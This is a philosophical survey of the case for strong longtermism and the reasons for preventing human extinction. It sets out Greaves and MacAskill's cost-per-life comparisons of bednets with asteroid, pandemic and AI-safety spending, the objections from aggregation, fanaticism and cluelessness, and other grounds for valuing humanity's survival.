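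The 2019 paper was mostly about Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 who wants to improve the world as much as possible. The 2021 paper is mostly about a society deciding how to spend its money, and Shivani comes in later. The later version also adds long replies to two objections, fanaticism and cluelessness, that the earlier draft barely discussed. Oxford University Press published the paper in September 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

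The axiological thesis follows from comparing the most good we can do in the near future with the most we can do in the far future. Suppose that the most good anyone can do in the next hundred years is 1 unit, and that some other option does at least 10 units of good after that without harming anyone sooner. The best option overall is then worth at least 10 units. If "near-best" means at least 90% of the best, a near-best option is worth at least 9 units. At most 1 of those can come from the near future, so at least 8 must come from the far future, and the option's far-future benefits are at least eight times its near-future ones.

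### What a hundred dollars buys

The argument then depends on whether the ratio is that large. Greaves and MacAskill use malaria bednets as their near-future benchmark, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, they use three estimates of the expected number of future people. The main estimate is 10²⁴, which depends on some chance of settling space. The low estimate is 10¹⁸. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes a million more years on Earth with ten billion lives per century, and gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

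Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how much spending on three kinds of protection would reduce risk. Astronomers could find nearly all the remaining undetected asteroids more than 10 km wide for at most $1.2 billion. The chance of a collision with one this century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that 1% of such collisions would cause extinction, and that a warning would let us reduce that danger by 5%. For pandemics, they start from a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction this century and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower that risk by 1%. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes.

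| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10²⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI beats bednets. This is awkward, because asteroids are the best understood of the three dangers and AI is the one for which Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence. Their 0.1% risk of catastrophe from advanced AI looks cautious beside surveys in which the median respondent put it at about 5%, but they have no comparable source for what $1 billion would achieve. If it prevented fewer than one in 400,000 AI catastrophes, instead of the one in a hundred they assume, bednets would do better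 on the restricted estimate.

Greaves and MacAskill think credences that low are unreasonable, though they call the issue contentious. Their figures also apply to additional spending in 2021, when the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. Each further billion presumably buys less as the field grows.

### Why the far future is not the same as existential risk

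A person could accept all this and still not put existential risk first. Beckstead's outline had a chapter called "The Case for Focusing on Existential Risk", but he replaced it with "The Case for Shaping the Far Future" in the thesis he submitted. There he recommends focusing on trajectory changes rather than on minimising existential risk.

The 2019 paper considers several other ways to help, including bringing progress forward. If every stage of progress arrives a year early and civilisation still ends on the same date, the gain is one extra year in the final, best state, minus one year like the present. That gain is modest if living standards soon level off, but enormous if the final state contains 10¹⁷ people with lives ten times as good as ours. If faster progress also brings the end forward by a year, there is no extra year in the final state and the net effect is to lose a year.

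Another is to improve a future world government. Suppose such a government has a 1% chance of forming this century, and that $1 billion of grants would make the average life under it 0.1% better, with a 0.1% chance that the effect lasts until civilisation ends. With 10¹⁵ people to come, the figure Greaves and MacAskill used in 2019, Shivani's $10,000 would do as much good as saving 100 lives, whereas the same sum would save about three people from malaria. A 0.1% improvement is far smaller in scale than an existential catastrophe, yet this project would satisfy strong longtermism if nothing better were available.

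Longtermism therefore supports prioritising existential risk only if reducing it does more for the far future, per dollar, than anything else we could do. Followers of Maxipok take this for granted. In the 2019 paper's example, Shivani does a thousand times more good by spending her money on AI risk than on world government, but the figures behind both estimates are assumed. She might do more good by funding research into which project is best, or by investing the money to spend later. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and two centuries later the funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively.

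The premise is harder to defend for extinction than for other catastrophes, and here the claim to breadth runs into trouble. As Greaves and MacAskill concede, many person-affecting theorists will deny that extinction is extremely bad. Their answer is to switch examples. If a hostile AI or a dictator with AI police took permanent control, an enormous population might still exist, and the question would be how well or badly its members lived. Almost every theory gives us a reason to want them to live well. (The narrow principles that Parfit attacked are an exception, but Greaves and MacAskill set such views aside as implausible.)

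This is a good defence of longtermism, but it supports the case for preventing extinction less than it seems to. Someone who rejects the total view can agree that the far future matters most and still spend all her money on preventing permanent tyranny and none on preventing asteroid impacts. She might even welcome extinction. In his lecture *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen considers the view that adding a happy life makes an outcome neither better nor worse, while adding a miserable one makes it worse. He thinks the long-run future could be overwhelmingly important on this view too. But if only the miserable lives count, a future that contains any is a reason against survival, unless something else about survival outweighs them.

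Other departures from utilitarianism weaken the case for strong longtermism less. A person who gives extra weight to the worst off might prefer to help today's poor, whose descendants will probably be richer, but could also favour long-term work, because the victims of a permanent tyranny could be even worse off. Discounting the future at 1% a year, however, defeats the case for strong longtermism, because everything that happens more than a century from now is then worth only about 37% of the whole, even if a constant population lives for ever.

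### From what is best to what we ought to do

Most non-utilitarians think that morality includes more than producing good outcomes. They believe in side-constraints, such as a ban on torture that holds even when torture would do more good, and in prerogatives, such as permission to spend money on one's own children. Greaves and MacAskill try to reach the deontic thesis without denying either. Their stakes-sensitivity argument runs:

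1. When the difference in value between our options is very great, no serious side-constraint is involved and the prerogatives are comparatively minor, we ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions that people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions we ought to choose a near-best option.

Together with the axiological thesis, this implies that we ought to choose options that are near-best for the far future. The case for the first premise draws on Britain during the Second World War, when a person could not excuse herself from every sacrifice by citing her ordinary right to luxuries or to live with her family. The second premise is easiest to accept for a donor who has already decided how much to give away, since she breaks no promise and harms nobody by choosing one charity over another. It is less certain for a government that would have to cut hospital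 budgets.

The cruder 2019 principle held that constraints and prerogatives tend to give way whenever the stakes are very high, which might license terrible acts for the sake of the future. The 2021 version applies only when there are no serious constraints. Greaves and MacAskill add that there is almost always a decent way to achieve a similar long-term good. They suggest, for example, that France could have become a liberal democracy without the guillotine.

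*In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* calls the revised principle "extremely modest", since moderate deontologists already allow high enough stakes to override even the most serious constraints. The essay also points out that a reason can determine what a good person would do even if we don't call the act a duty. That may be the safer claim for longtermists, but it gives up the sense of "ought" that is tied to blame.

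In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle and doubts that any such argument will work for the projects Greaves and MacAskill have in mind. He appeals to the non-identity problem, which Parfit raised with the cases of Clare and the energy policy. A soldier's sacrifice protects people who would otherwise suffer. But work on AI safety will change who is born, so if we do nothing, nobody in the worse future can complain that we could have made her life go better.

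Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same is true of climate change. Most of its victims are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people come to exist, yet governments clearly ought to act. This shows that we can have obligations in such cases, but not that those obligations are as strong as the total value at stake would suggest. A deontologist can also say that burning coal inflicts floods and heatwaves on people, whoever they turn out to be, whereas failing to fund AI research inflicts nothing on anyone. Most deontologists think that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help, so they could accept the climate duty and deny the longtermist one.

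### A whole life against a tenth of a second

The objection that most limits longtermism's claim to rest on more than utilitarianism concerns adding up small benefits to different people. Suppose we can either save one person's life or give lollipops to any number of others. Many people think we should save the life, however many lollipops there are. On non-aggregative views, different people's claims don't add up at all. On partially aggregative views, they add up only when each is large enough to be relevant to the claims on the other side. Enough people facing paralysis could outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people missing out on a lollipop could.

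When benefits are uncertain, how we measure a person's claim matters. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill described a choice between saving Alice for certain and holding a lottery that will save one of a million other people. The options tie if we measure claims by results (ex post), because one person lives either way. But if we measure claims by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante), we should save Alice, because she stands to gain her whole life and each of the others only a one in a million chance of being saved.

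We can put their 2021 figures for AI into this form. Suppose that a $4,000 operation would save Alice's life and give her another 80 years. The same $4,000 spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 25 billion. If there are 10¹⁴ people to come, each with 80 years of good life at stake, the expected gain is 4,000 lives, and the total view favours AI safety by 4,000 to 1. But each future person gains only a 1 in 25 billion chance of 80 years, which is worth about a tenth of a second. On a partially aggregative view that assesses claims before the outcome is known, a tenth of a second is too small to count against Alice's claim, even if 10²⁴ future people would each gain it.

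Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, presents cases with and without risk in which non-aggregative and partially aggregative views oppose strong longtermism, and traces the conflict to the stakes principle. This diagnosis seems right, because when moderate deontologists allow very high stakes to override a constraint, they usually imagine a million people who will each die otherwise, not a huge sum of individually trivial claims.

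Measuring claims by results looks more promising for longtermists, because if the money does prevent a catastrophe, it gives trillions of people a whole life's worth of benefit each. But Emma Curran has argued that longtermist projects typically give future people very weak claims on this approach too. One reason to agree is that we should presumably discount a claim if it is very unlikely that anyone will ever have it. If we did not, any project with some chance of preventing a death would compete on equal terms with a certain rescue.

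Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add small claims would rule out too many obligations. One soldier, one voter or one person cutting her carbon emissions makes only a tiny difference to anyone else's prospects, yet at least some of these people are clearly required to act. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Alice's case involves exactly that, so their reply does not answer the objection in its strongest form.

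Partial aggregation is less of a problem for the axiological thesis. Suppose that enough broken legs outweigh a death, enough sprained ankles outweigh those broken legs, and enough headaches outweigh those sprains, but no number of headaches outweighs a death. These judgements form a cycle. Most philosophers think that "better than" cannot be cyclic, so defenders of partial aggregation usually offer it as a view about what we ought to do. They can agree that spending the $4,000 on AI would be better for the world and still hold that we ought to save Alice.

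### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Even people willing to add up claims may dislike gambling on remote chances. Suppose we can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if we take it, we will almost certainly save no one and the thousand will die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers such a gamble once the prize is large enough, however small the chance of winning. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

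They answer that the alternatives may be worse, citing a proof by Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas. Suppose a person can save a thousand lives for certain, and is offered a trade that cuts the chance of success by 1% of its current value but multiplies the number of lives by ten. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. But after about 2,750 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. To avoid this outcome, she has to refuse one of the trades, however many lives it offers. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that allow this refusal timid, and show that they lead to extreme risk aversion in some cases. Timid theories can also make a choice depend on what is happening in distant places that the choice cannot affect.

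In his thesis, Beckstead treated this as a genuine paradox and offered no solution. He recommended that we keep using our inconsistent principles, but "tastefully", because we know of no consistent set that does better. This advice is honest, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether her donation to AI research is a tasteful use of expected value or a fanatical one.

Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the chances are so remote. People wear helmets and seat belts to avoid a one in a million risk of death, about the risk of cycling 35 miles or driving 500. On the estimates above, a society that spent $1 billion on making AI safer would have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Shivani's $10,000 would have a one in ten billion chance, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that the worry about remote chances may be sound for individuals.

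This reply covers only one of the small probabilities. The figure of 10²⁴ future people also depends on unlikely scenarios, such as settling the Milky Way. Anyone unwilling to rely on those scenarios has to go back to the restricted estimate, on which spending to reduce AI risk still does more good than spending on bednets, but spending to reduce asteroid or pandemic risk does not.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Evaluating Strong Longtermism*, recommends tail discounting, which gives little or no weight to the most extreme and improbable outcomes at either end of the range. If we apply this to the difference Shivani makes, her one in ten billion chance is discounted. But if we apply it to how the world might turn out, a catastrophe with a 0.1% probability is not in the extreme tail, so a small reduction in that probability still counts. Greaves and MacAskill think that altruists should care about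 how the world turns out, whoever brings it about.

Heikkinen concludes that strong longtermism is best understood as a public philosophy, a true account of what states should do and not a guide to private morality. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, similarly argue that the standard case may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Spending on a larger scale also helps a little with the problem that each future person's claim is small. If bednets save one life for every 800 people who receive them, each recipient gains a 1 in 800 chance of survival. When $4,000 is at stake, that is about 30 million times the chance that AI spending gives each future person. When $1 billion is at stake, it is only 125 times as large, because more AI spending raises each future person's chance, while more bednet spending reaches more people without improving any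 one recipient's chance. But a state choosing between AI research and patients who need an operation to survive would still face many claims as strong as Alice's.

### Can anyone estimate the long-run effects?

Critics also doubt that we can predict anything useful about the far future. Even a trip to the shops changes who is born centuries from now, for better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill think this kind of ignorance is harmless, because we have no reason to expect going to do more good than harm, or the reverse, so the unknown effects cancel out when we compare expected values. Funding AI safety is different, since it has an intended effect. They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

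A more worrying comparison is with someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. Not knowing how much good science would do, he might have tried to spread Christianity by force. We may be missing something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a rational person can set aside some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of and still act on her best estimate. This is true, but it would also have been true of such a crusader. It shows that he could have been rational, but does little to help a donor avoid his mistake.

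Some philosophers conclude that we should not have precise estimates. Suppose the evidence allows anything from a 0.001 percentage point fall in AI risk per $1 billion to a rise a tenth as large. On the restricted estimate, $100 would then do somewhere between 100 lives' worth of good and 10 lives' worth of harm. If one option is better than another only when it does more good on every reasonable estimate, spending on AI safety is not better than spending on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range extends so low, but they are less sure of this than of their claim about single best estimates. Imprecise estimates would not make bednets the better option either, because saving a child from malaria also has unknown effects in the year 3000.

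Our influence might also fade. Christian Tarsney models this by supposing that we can nudge the world into a better lasting state, but later events may wipe out the difference. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation we saved, or, if we failed to save it, a new intelligent species might evolve and take its place. If such events happen at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that our influence survives for *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and on average it lasts 1/*r* years.

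With ten billion lives per century and the costs given earlier, AI spending beats bednets if these events happen less than about once every 250 years. Pandemic spending beats bednets only if they happen less than once every 1.4 million years. The requirement is much weaker if civilisation spreads through space, because the volume it occupies, and so its value per year, then grows roughly with the cube of time. The total benefit is then proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so halving *r*, the rate of these events, makes the benefit sixteen times as large instead of twice. Tarsney concludes that the case looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some common views of the world it depends heavily on very small chances of astronomical payoffs, which brings back the problem of fanaticism.

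### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Someone who accepts all the replies may be committed to a narrower form of longtermism than she thinks. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney observe that the standard arguments concern a few risks, a few kinds of decision and the value of the next dollar. They call this the minimal form. The expansive form holds that there are many ways to improve the far future, that these determine the value of our options in nearly every decision, and that they will continue to do so for decades even if we invest heavily in longtermist causes. Greaves and Tarsney do not firmly conclude which form is more plausible.

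The 2019 paper leaned towards the expansive form. In its example, a grantmaker named Sophie must choose between treating children for worms in two countries. She can treat more children per dollar in one, but the other's economy is growing faster. The benefits to each child's later income and to the next generation therefore compound more quickly there, which could make it the better choice. Greaves and MacAskill admitted that this example spans decades, not millennia. By 2021 they were defending strong longtermism only for the most important decisions, and in a footnote they said they weren't sure whether it would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

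Diminishing returns can limit the argument sooner than the size of the future suggests. If the first $1 billion spent on AI safety saved an expected 100 lives per $100, the figure for 10¹⁴ future people, and each further billion did half as much good as the one before, the thirteenth billion would do less good than the same money spent on bednets. With 10¹⁸ future people, that point would come at the twenty-seventh billion, and with 10²⁴, at the forty-seventh. The rate of decline is invented and real returns may fall far more slowly, but on these numbers ten billion times as many future people would justify only about four times as much spending. If reducing existential risk is the best way to help the far future, minimal longtermism supports the ranking claim that existential risk deserves the next dollar more than any other cause. The dominance claim needs something close to the expansive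 form of longtermism, and so far nobody has shown that the far future should determine ordinary decisions such as where a town builds its next school.

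## Reasons that do not depend on the size of the future (from 2013)

Several reasons for preventing extinction require no estimate of how many people could live after us. A person might value what humanity already is, feel indebted to those who made sacrifices for it, or doubt that her own work would mean much if nobody came after her. Someone who refuses to add up many people's tiny claims can still accept these reasons. But their strength is harder to judge because it can't be calculated from the number of future people.

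### Jonas and Schell

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology creates a new duty to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thought we owe this duty to the idea of humanity, which ought to have living examples, and not to the unborn, since nobody has a right to be born. On his view, a person may therefore risk her own life, but no generation may risk the species. The word "genuine" extends the duty to humanity's character, so replacing free people with contented, engineered servants would also violate it.

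Jonas thought that when predictions about a powerful technology conflict, we should give more weight to the predictions of disaster. Jonathan Schell went further in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He argued that once we know nuclear war might cause extinction, we must treat that possibility as morally equivalent to a certainty, because nobody would get a second chance. He also thought that art, marriage and politics lose much of their meaning if no later generation will inherit the world.

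A strict ban on gambling with humanity works only when one option is safe. If virus research might cause a pandemic but abandoning it would leave us defenceless against a natural one, both options are gambles. We then have to compare probabilities, which Schell's rule forbids.

### Scheffler's infertile world

Scheffler discussed a subject close to Schell's thought about art and marriage in *The Afterlife* (2012), a series of lectures that appeared in the book *Death and the Afterlife* in 2013. He used "afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after we die. He asked his audience to imagine that they would live to a normal age, but that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their deaths. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists activities that he expected people to value less in that situation, including medical research,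 political activism, improving infrastructure and having children, and possibly literature, theoretical physics and the pleasures of food and sex.

People in this doomsday scenario would also grieve for friends and children who were about to die young. To remove that complication, Scheffler turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and will die out without anyone dying early. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes James's description of a world of "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise" in which people lose interest even in immediate pleasures. Scheffler found this plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such worlds would stop valuing much of what they now care about.

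We know that we and everyone we love will die, yet we keep working. If we would stop working on learning that no strangers would live after us, then in that respect their existence matters more to us than our own survival. Scheffler concluded that people are less self-centred than they suppose. There don't have to be many of these strangers. A cancer researcher needs patients a few decades from now, and few people lose interest in their work because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

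In comments published with the lectures, the philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt doubted that the damage would spread so far. Frankfurt thought that comfort, pleasure and anything else we value for its own sake could keep their value. People might also replace the projects that had become pointless and have lives as good as before, though they could still reasonably lament being the last. Nobody has lived through the infertility scenario, and a novelist's guess is weak evidence of how people would behave in it.

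The harm could come from knowing that the end is near or from the end itself. If everyone died painlessly tonight without warning, nobody would suffer James's malaise. Scheffler's argument applies to that case only if the value of what we do depends on what actually happens later. This is plausible for cancer research, which is wasted if nobody is left to treat, but much less plausible for a dinner with friends last week.

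### Greaves on reasons of attachment

Scheffler (2018) offered four kinds of reason that do not depend on beneficence in *Why worry about future generations?* Reasons of interest rest on his earlier observation that the value of many of our activities depends on human survival. Reasons of love apply to people who love humanity and would be distressed by its destruction. Reasons of valuation apply to people who value things such as beautiful singing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes, and so want them to continue. Reasons of reciprocity arise because future people depend on us for their existence, while we depend on them for the value of our lives.

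In a 2019 review, Greaves objects that two of these mostly describe what people already care about. Someone who asks why she should worry about future generations, and is told that she loves humanity, can still ask why she should love it. Greaves also objects to reasons of interest, finding it "somewhat grotesque" to protect quadrillions of people because doing so makes one feel better about one's own life. Scheffler rejects that reading and says we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they matter to us. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing to reasons of love and valuation, or to the fact that future people matter.

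She also doubts that it is healthy to want future generations to need us, when we could learn to appreciate the present for itself. She concludes that Scheffler's reasons, charitably interpreted, all derive from the broadly utilitarian claim that the world goes far better if future generations exist and flourish.

That last step is unjustified, because future generations can matter without mattering in proportion to their number. Most of Scheffler's reasons fit that view better than the total view. A father also has reason to protect his daughter even if he can't show that she deserves love more than other children do. But Greaves is right that an appeal to attachment has no force for people who lack it, such as misanthropes.

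Attachments also have an odd implication for when humanity should end. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations, whenever they live. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, which could leave our descendants with a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. If some generation must be the last, delaying extinction by ten generations shifts the loss to different people. The gain is that ten more generations live with successors, but counting this as better again makes the number of future people matter.

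### Frick and the value of humanity itself

Johann Frick (2017) bases the case for ensuring human survival on humanity's final value, meaning its value for its own sake, rather than on anyone's attachments or the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives. Fanciullo explains that Frick compares humanity with natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. To respond properly to the value of such things, one must be disposed to ensure that they survive.

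Someone who values a language wants people to go on speaking it, but doesn't have to want as many speakers as possible. Similarly, a person who accepts Frick's view can think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, and still think that extinction would be terrible. She can also agree with Parfit that the last 1% of deaths would matter most, because the survivors could have carried on human history. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. In that case, though, other people will outlive them.

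Frick thinks humanity's value depends on more than biological survival. He imagines a world in which each generation vanishes without trace before the next arrives. The species continues, but without its history, its traditions or any relationships between parents and children. This example suggests that a collapse would also destroy much of humanity's value if the survivors forgot nearly everything. A permanent dictatorship that kept museums and schools open might destroy less of that value, however miserable its people were, so we would need another reason to explain most of what is wrong with the dictatorship.

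Whether posthumans could preserve this value depends on what "humanity" means, a word philosophers use in many ways, as Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* (2024). If it means a biological species, machines cannot carry on its value, but if it means a shared history and culture, descendants who inherited them might. The comparison with art suggests that successors should not simply replace us, because someone who loves a painting would not let it burn in exchange for a slightly better one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude in general, arguing that we have reason to conserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something somewhat better.

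### What contractualists can object to

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a narrower conclusion in 2017 using contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. Under contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it. Objections must be personal, so a person can object to what a principle would do to her, but not to a loss that affects nobody.

Finneron-Burns considered four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepted only the last two. She rejected the first because people who never come into existence cannot object to anything, and the second because the end of civilisation is not in itself a loss to any particular person.

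On her account, a nuclear war that killed everyone would be gravely wrong, for much the same reasons as a war that killed nearly everyone. Secretly sterilising the world's population would also be wrong, because it would take a major choice away from living people and distress many of them. But if everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, the extinction that followed would not be wrong. Scheffler's conjecture narrows this exception, because if life among the last few million people would be as bleak as James imagined, some of them could object on their own behalf.

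Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, criticised Frick's and Finneron-Burns's assumptions about people who might never exist. Beard and Kaczmarek think contractualists can accept that a person benefits from coming into existence with a good life. A contractualist who accepts this still has to explain who could complain if that person never exists.

Contractualists can more easily condemn a permanent tyranny, because its subjects will exist and suffer. They disagree about how much it matters that most of those subjects would never have been born in a free world.

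### Ord's five grounds

In *The Precipice*, Ord listed five grounds for caring about existential risk. The one he emphasises most is the loss of our future, and its force depends on how large that future would be. The others are the present, the past, civilisational virtue and cosmic significance. The present covers the deaths and suffering of people alive when a catastrophe happens, which contractualists also count.

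In his argument from civilisational virtue, Ord treats humanity as if it were a single agent with a character. He compares it to an adolescent who has become strong enough to destroy himself but has not yet learned patience or prudence. This explains why we might criticise a civilisation for taking a 10% risk of extinction even if it survived. But taking a risk is imprudent only if one stands to lose something valuable, so the argument needs one of the other grounds to explain why humanity's survival is valuable. It also gives little reason to object to a voluntary extinction that people chose after long, careful thought, unless the choice revealed a vice such as ingratitude.

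The cosmic ground applies if there is no other intelligent life in the universe. Humans would then be the only beings able to understand the universe or act for moral reasons, and our extinction would leave it without either capacity. If there are thousands of other civilisations, our extinction would still be a loss, but not on this ground. A few thousand people with books and telescopes might be enough to preserve these capacities, and intelligent machines that could appreciate the universe might do better than we can. A world tyranny would destroy these capacities only if it ended inquiry and moral choice.

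Ord's appeal to the past includes gratitude for what earlier generations passed on and a duty to continue what they began. He adds that if humanity went extinct, it could never make amends for its past injustices.

### Debts to people who made sacrifices

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard developed the appeal to the past into an argument that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong someone. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a very ill stranger, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Kaczmarek and Beard think Jeff has wronged Michael.

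They call their explanation the Unfinished Business Account. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that duty did not require, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. If the other person then fails to promote that good, she wrongs the one who made the sacrifice. Many of our forebears gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, so a generation that ended humanity would wrong them by making their sacrifices less worthwhile.

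In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) objected that it is unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice involves. She also denied that we could betray our forebears' trust, because trust requires an agreement, which we could never have made with them. She imagined someone who gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education. She thinks they betray no trust if they spend it on a new kitchen.

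Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust, but may be justified if saving the money would be too great a sacrifice. She trusted them to respond to moral reasons, whatever her own wishes were. An advantage of this reply is that it does not require us to finish every project for which people died, since a crusader's death, for example, gives us no reason to spread his religion by force.

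Finneron-Burns also looked for a point at which a sacrifice counts as worthwhile. A soldier who died liberating France in 1944 has already helped to secure eighty years of freedom for others, and it would be strange to say that he died for nothing if humanity ended in 2100. Kaczmarek and Beard avoid saying this by allowing that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile. Whether we have a duty to make it more worthwhile depends on how worthwhile it would be without our help, how much we would have to give up to help, and how well that burden fits with those we are disposed to bear anyway. This is a sensible answer, but it makes the duty weakest where past sacrifices have already achieved most.

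Their limits on the debt also create a problem for their central case. They hold that nobody can oblige us to sacrifice more than she did, and that a decisive duty to the past should be broadly consistent with our long-term interests and our idea of a good life. In a unanimous voluntary extinction, nobody wants children, so continuing the species would require at least some people to raise children against their own idea of a good life. Kaczmarek and Beard can still say that the extinction would be wrong in one respect, but on their own terms it might be permissible overall. Their account more clearly supports ordinary precautions, such as laboratory inspections, which require far less sacrifice from each of us than many of our forebears made.

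Finneron-Burns also objected that Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without support, that future people benefit from coming into existence. They reply that a good life can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. A nuclear war would have changed who was born, so if existence could not benefit us, most of us would have no reason to be grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who prevented the firing of nuclear weapons during Cold War false alarms. In Kaczmarek and Beard's view, the people who can complain if this benefit is lost are those who made sacrifices to bring it about, not those who are never born. Many who made such sacrifices are dead, so readers who think that the dead cannot be wronged will reject much of the argument.

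### A Thomist Christian case

*Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener, 2021) gives a religious argument based on the ideas of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. The argument concerns cases in which humans cause their own extinction and leave no other form of intelligence behind.

Riedener first appeals to natural law. Aquinas thought that God's plan for us shows in our natural inclinations, including the inclination to have and raise children. Some people are permitted to remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If it drove itself extinct, it would permanently fail in every human purpose, since all of them require survival.

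Riedener also argues from humility. Aquinas considered pride the gravest sin and held that decisions about life and death belong to God. A species that died through technology it could not control would have overestimated its power and, in doing so, made a life-and-death decision on an astronomical scale. This part of the argument uses the size of the future to show how serious the sin would be.

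The remaining consideration is the special value of humanity. For Aquinas, humans are the only physical creatures made in God's image, so our extinction would remove the most valuable part of the physical creation. On his view, a flourishing society differs in kind from a single lizard enjoying the sun, whereas a standard utilitarian sees only a difference of degree.

Riedener argues that believing God will not allow us to go extinct does not excuse us from guarding against extinction, just as faith in providence does not excuse drivers from checking their brakes. Riedener adds that the Bible contains more visions of the end than promises of a boundless future. We can also be at fault for risking extinction without intending it. Aquinas allowed people to cause harm that they foresee but do not intend only if the good they seek is proportionate and they have no less harmful way to achieve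 it. A professor who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to reach a meeting on time fails this test. Riedener argues that a civilisation also fails it if it develops dangerous technology without precautions that would preserve most of the benefits.

Riedener concludes that we have a perfect negative duty to avoid causing our own extinction, which means no amount of charity elsewhere can make up for neglecting it. The duty is limited, because Christians may not kill, lie or steal to reduce the risk. He thinks Christians have reason to donate to existential risk reduction even if this leaves considerably less for traditional charity.

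This conclusion about donations is harder to accept than the rest. A company that builds a dangerous machine clearly has a duty not to cause harm. A parishioner choosing between famine relief and AI safety research is not endangering anyone, and her donation would help stop others from doing so, which usually counts as charity. Riedener reasons about what humanity does collectively, so he needs a further argument to show how much of the collective duty falls on her.

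Christians have also disagreed about the value of having children. Riedener mentions that the apostle Paul seems to have thought it best for everyone to be celibate, and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered reproduction evil. But he thinks nonreligious people could accept similar arguments if they believe that humans have a proper role, or that humanity has a special value.

### How far the grounds reach

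The table leaves out two of Ord's grounds, the future and the present. Several entries are inferences from the arguments above, because those arguments are mostly about extinction.

| Ground | Painless, voluntary extinction | Lasting collapse or tyranny | Posthuman successors | Sacrifice it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to preserve genuine human life | Wrong | Wrong if it destroys humanity's character | Acceptable only if their lives are genuinely human | Very large, with no clear limit |
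| Attachments and projects | Bad for people whose projects need successors | Bad if it ends what they value | Acceptable if they continue the projects | As much as people's attachments support |
| Final value of humanity | Bad | Bad if history and culture disappear | Depends on what "humanity" means | No stated amount |
| Contractualism | Not wrong if nobody suffers | Wrong if the victims can object | Acceptable if nobody has a reasonable objection | What people can reasonably require of each other |
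| Civilisational virtue | Objectionable only if the choice shows a vice | Objectionable if carelessness causes it | Acceptable after a careful transition | Prudent precautions |
| Cosmic significance | Bad if we are alone | Bad if inquiry and moral choice end | Acceptable if they can understand and act morally | No stated amount |
| Debts to the past | Wrong in one respect | Wrong in one respect, because it wastes sacrifices | Acceptable if they benefit from the sacrifices | No more than our forebears gave |
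| Thomist Christianity | Gravely wrong | Open | Open | Considerable, by permissible means |

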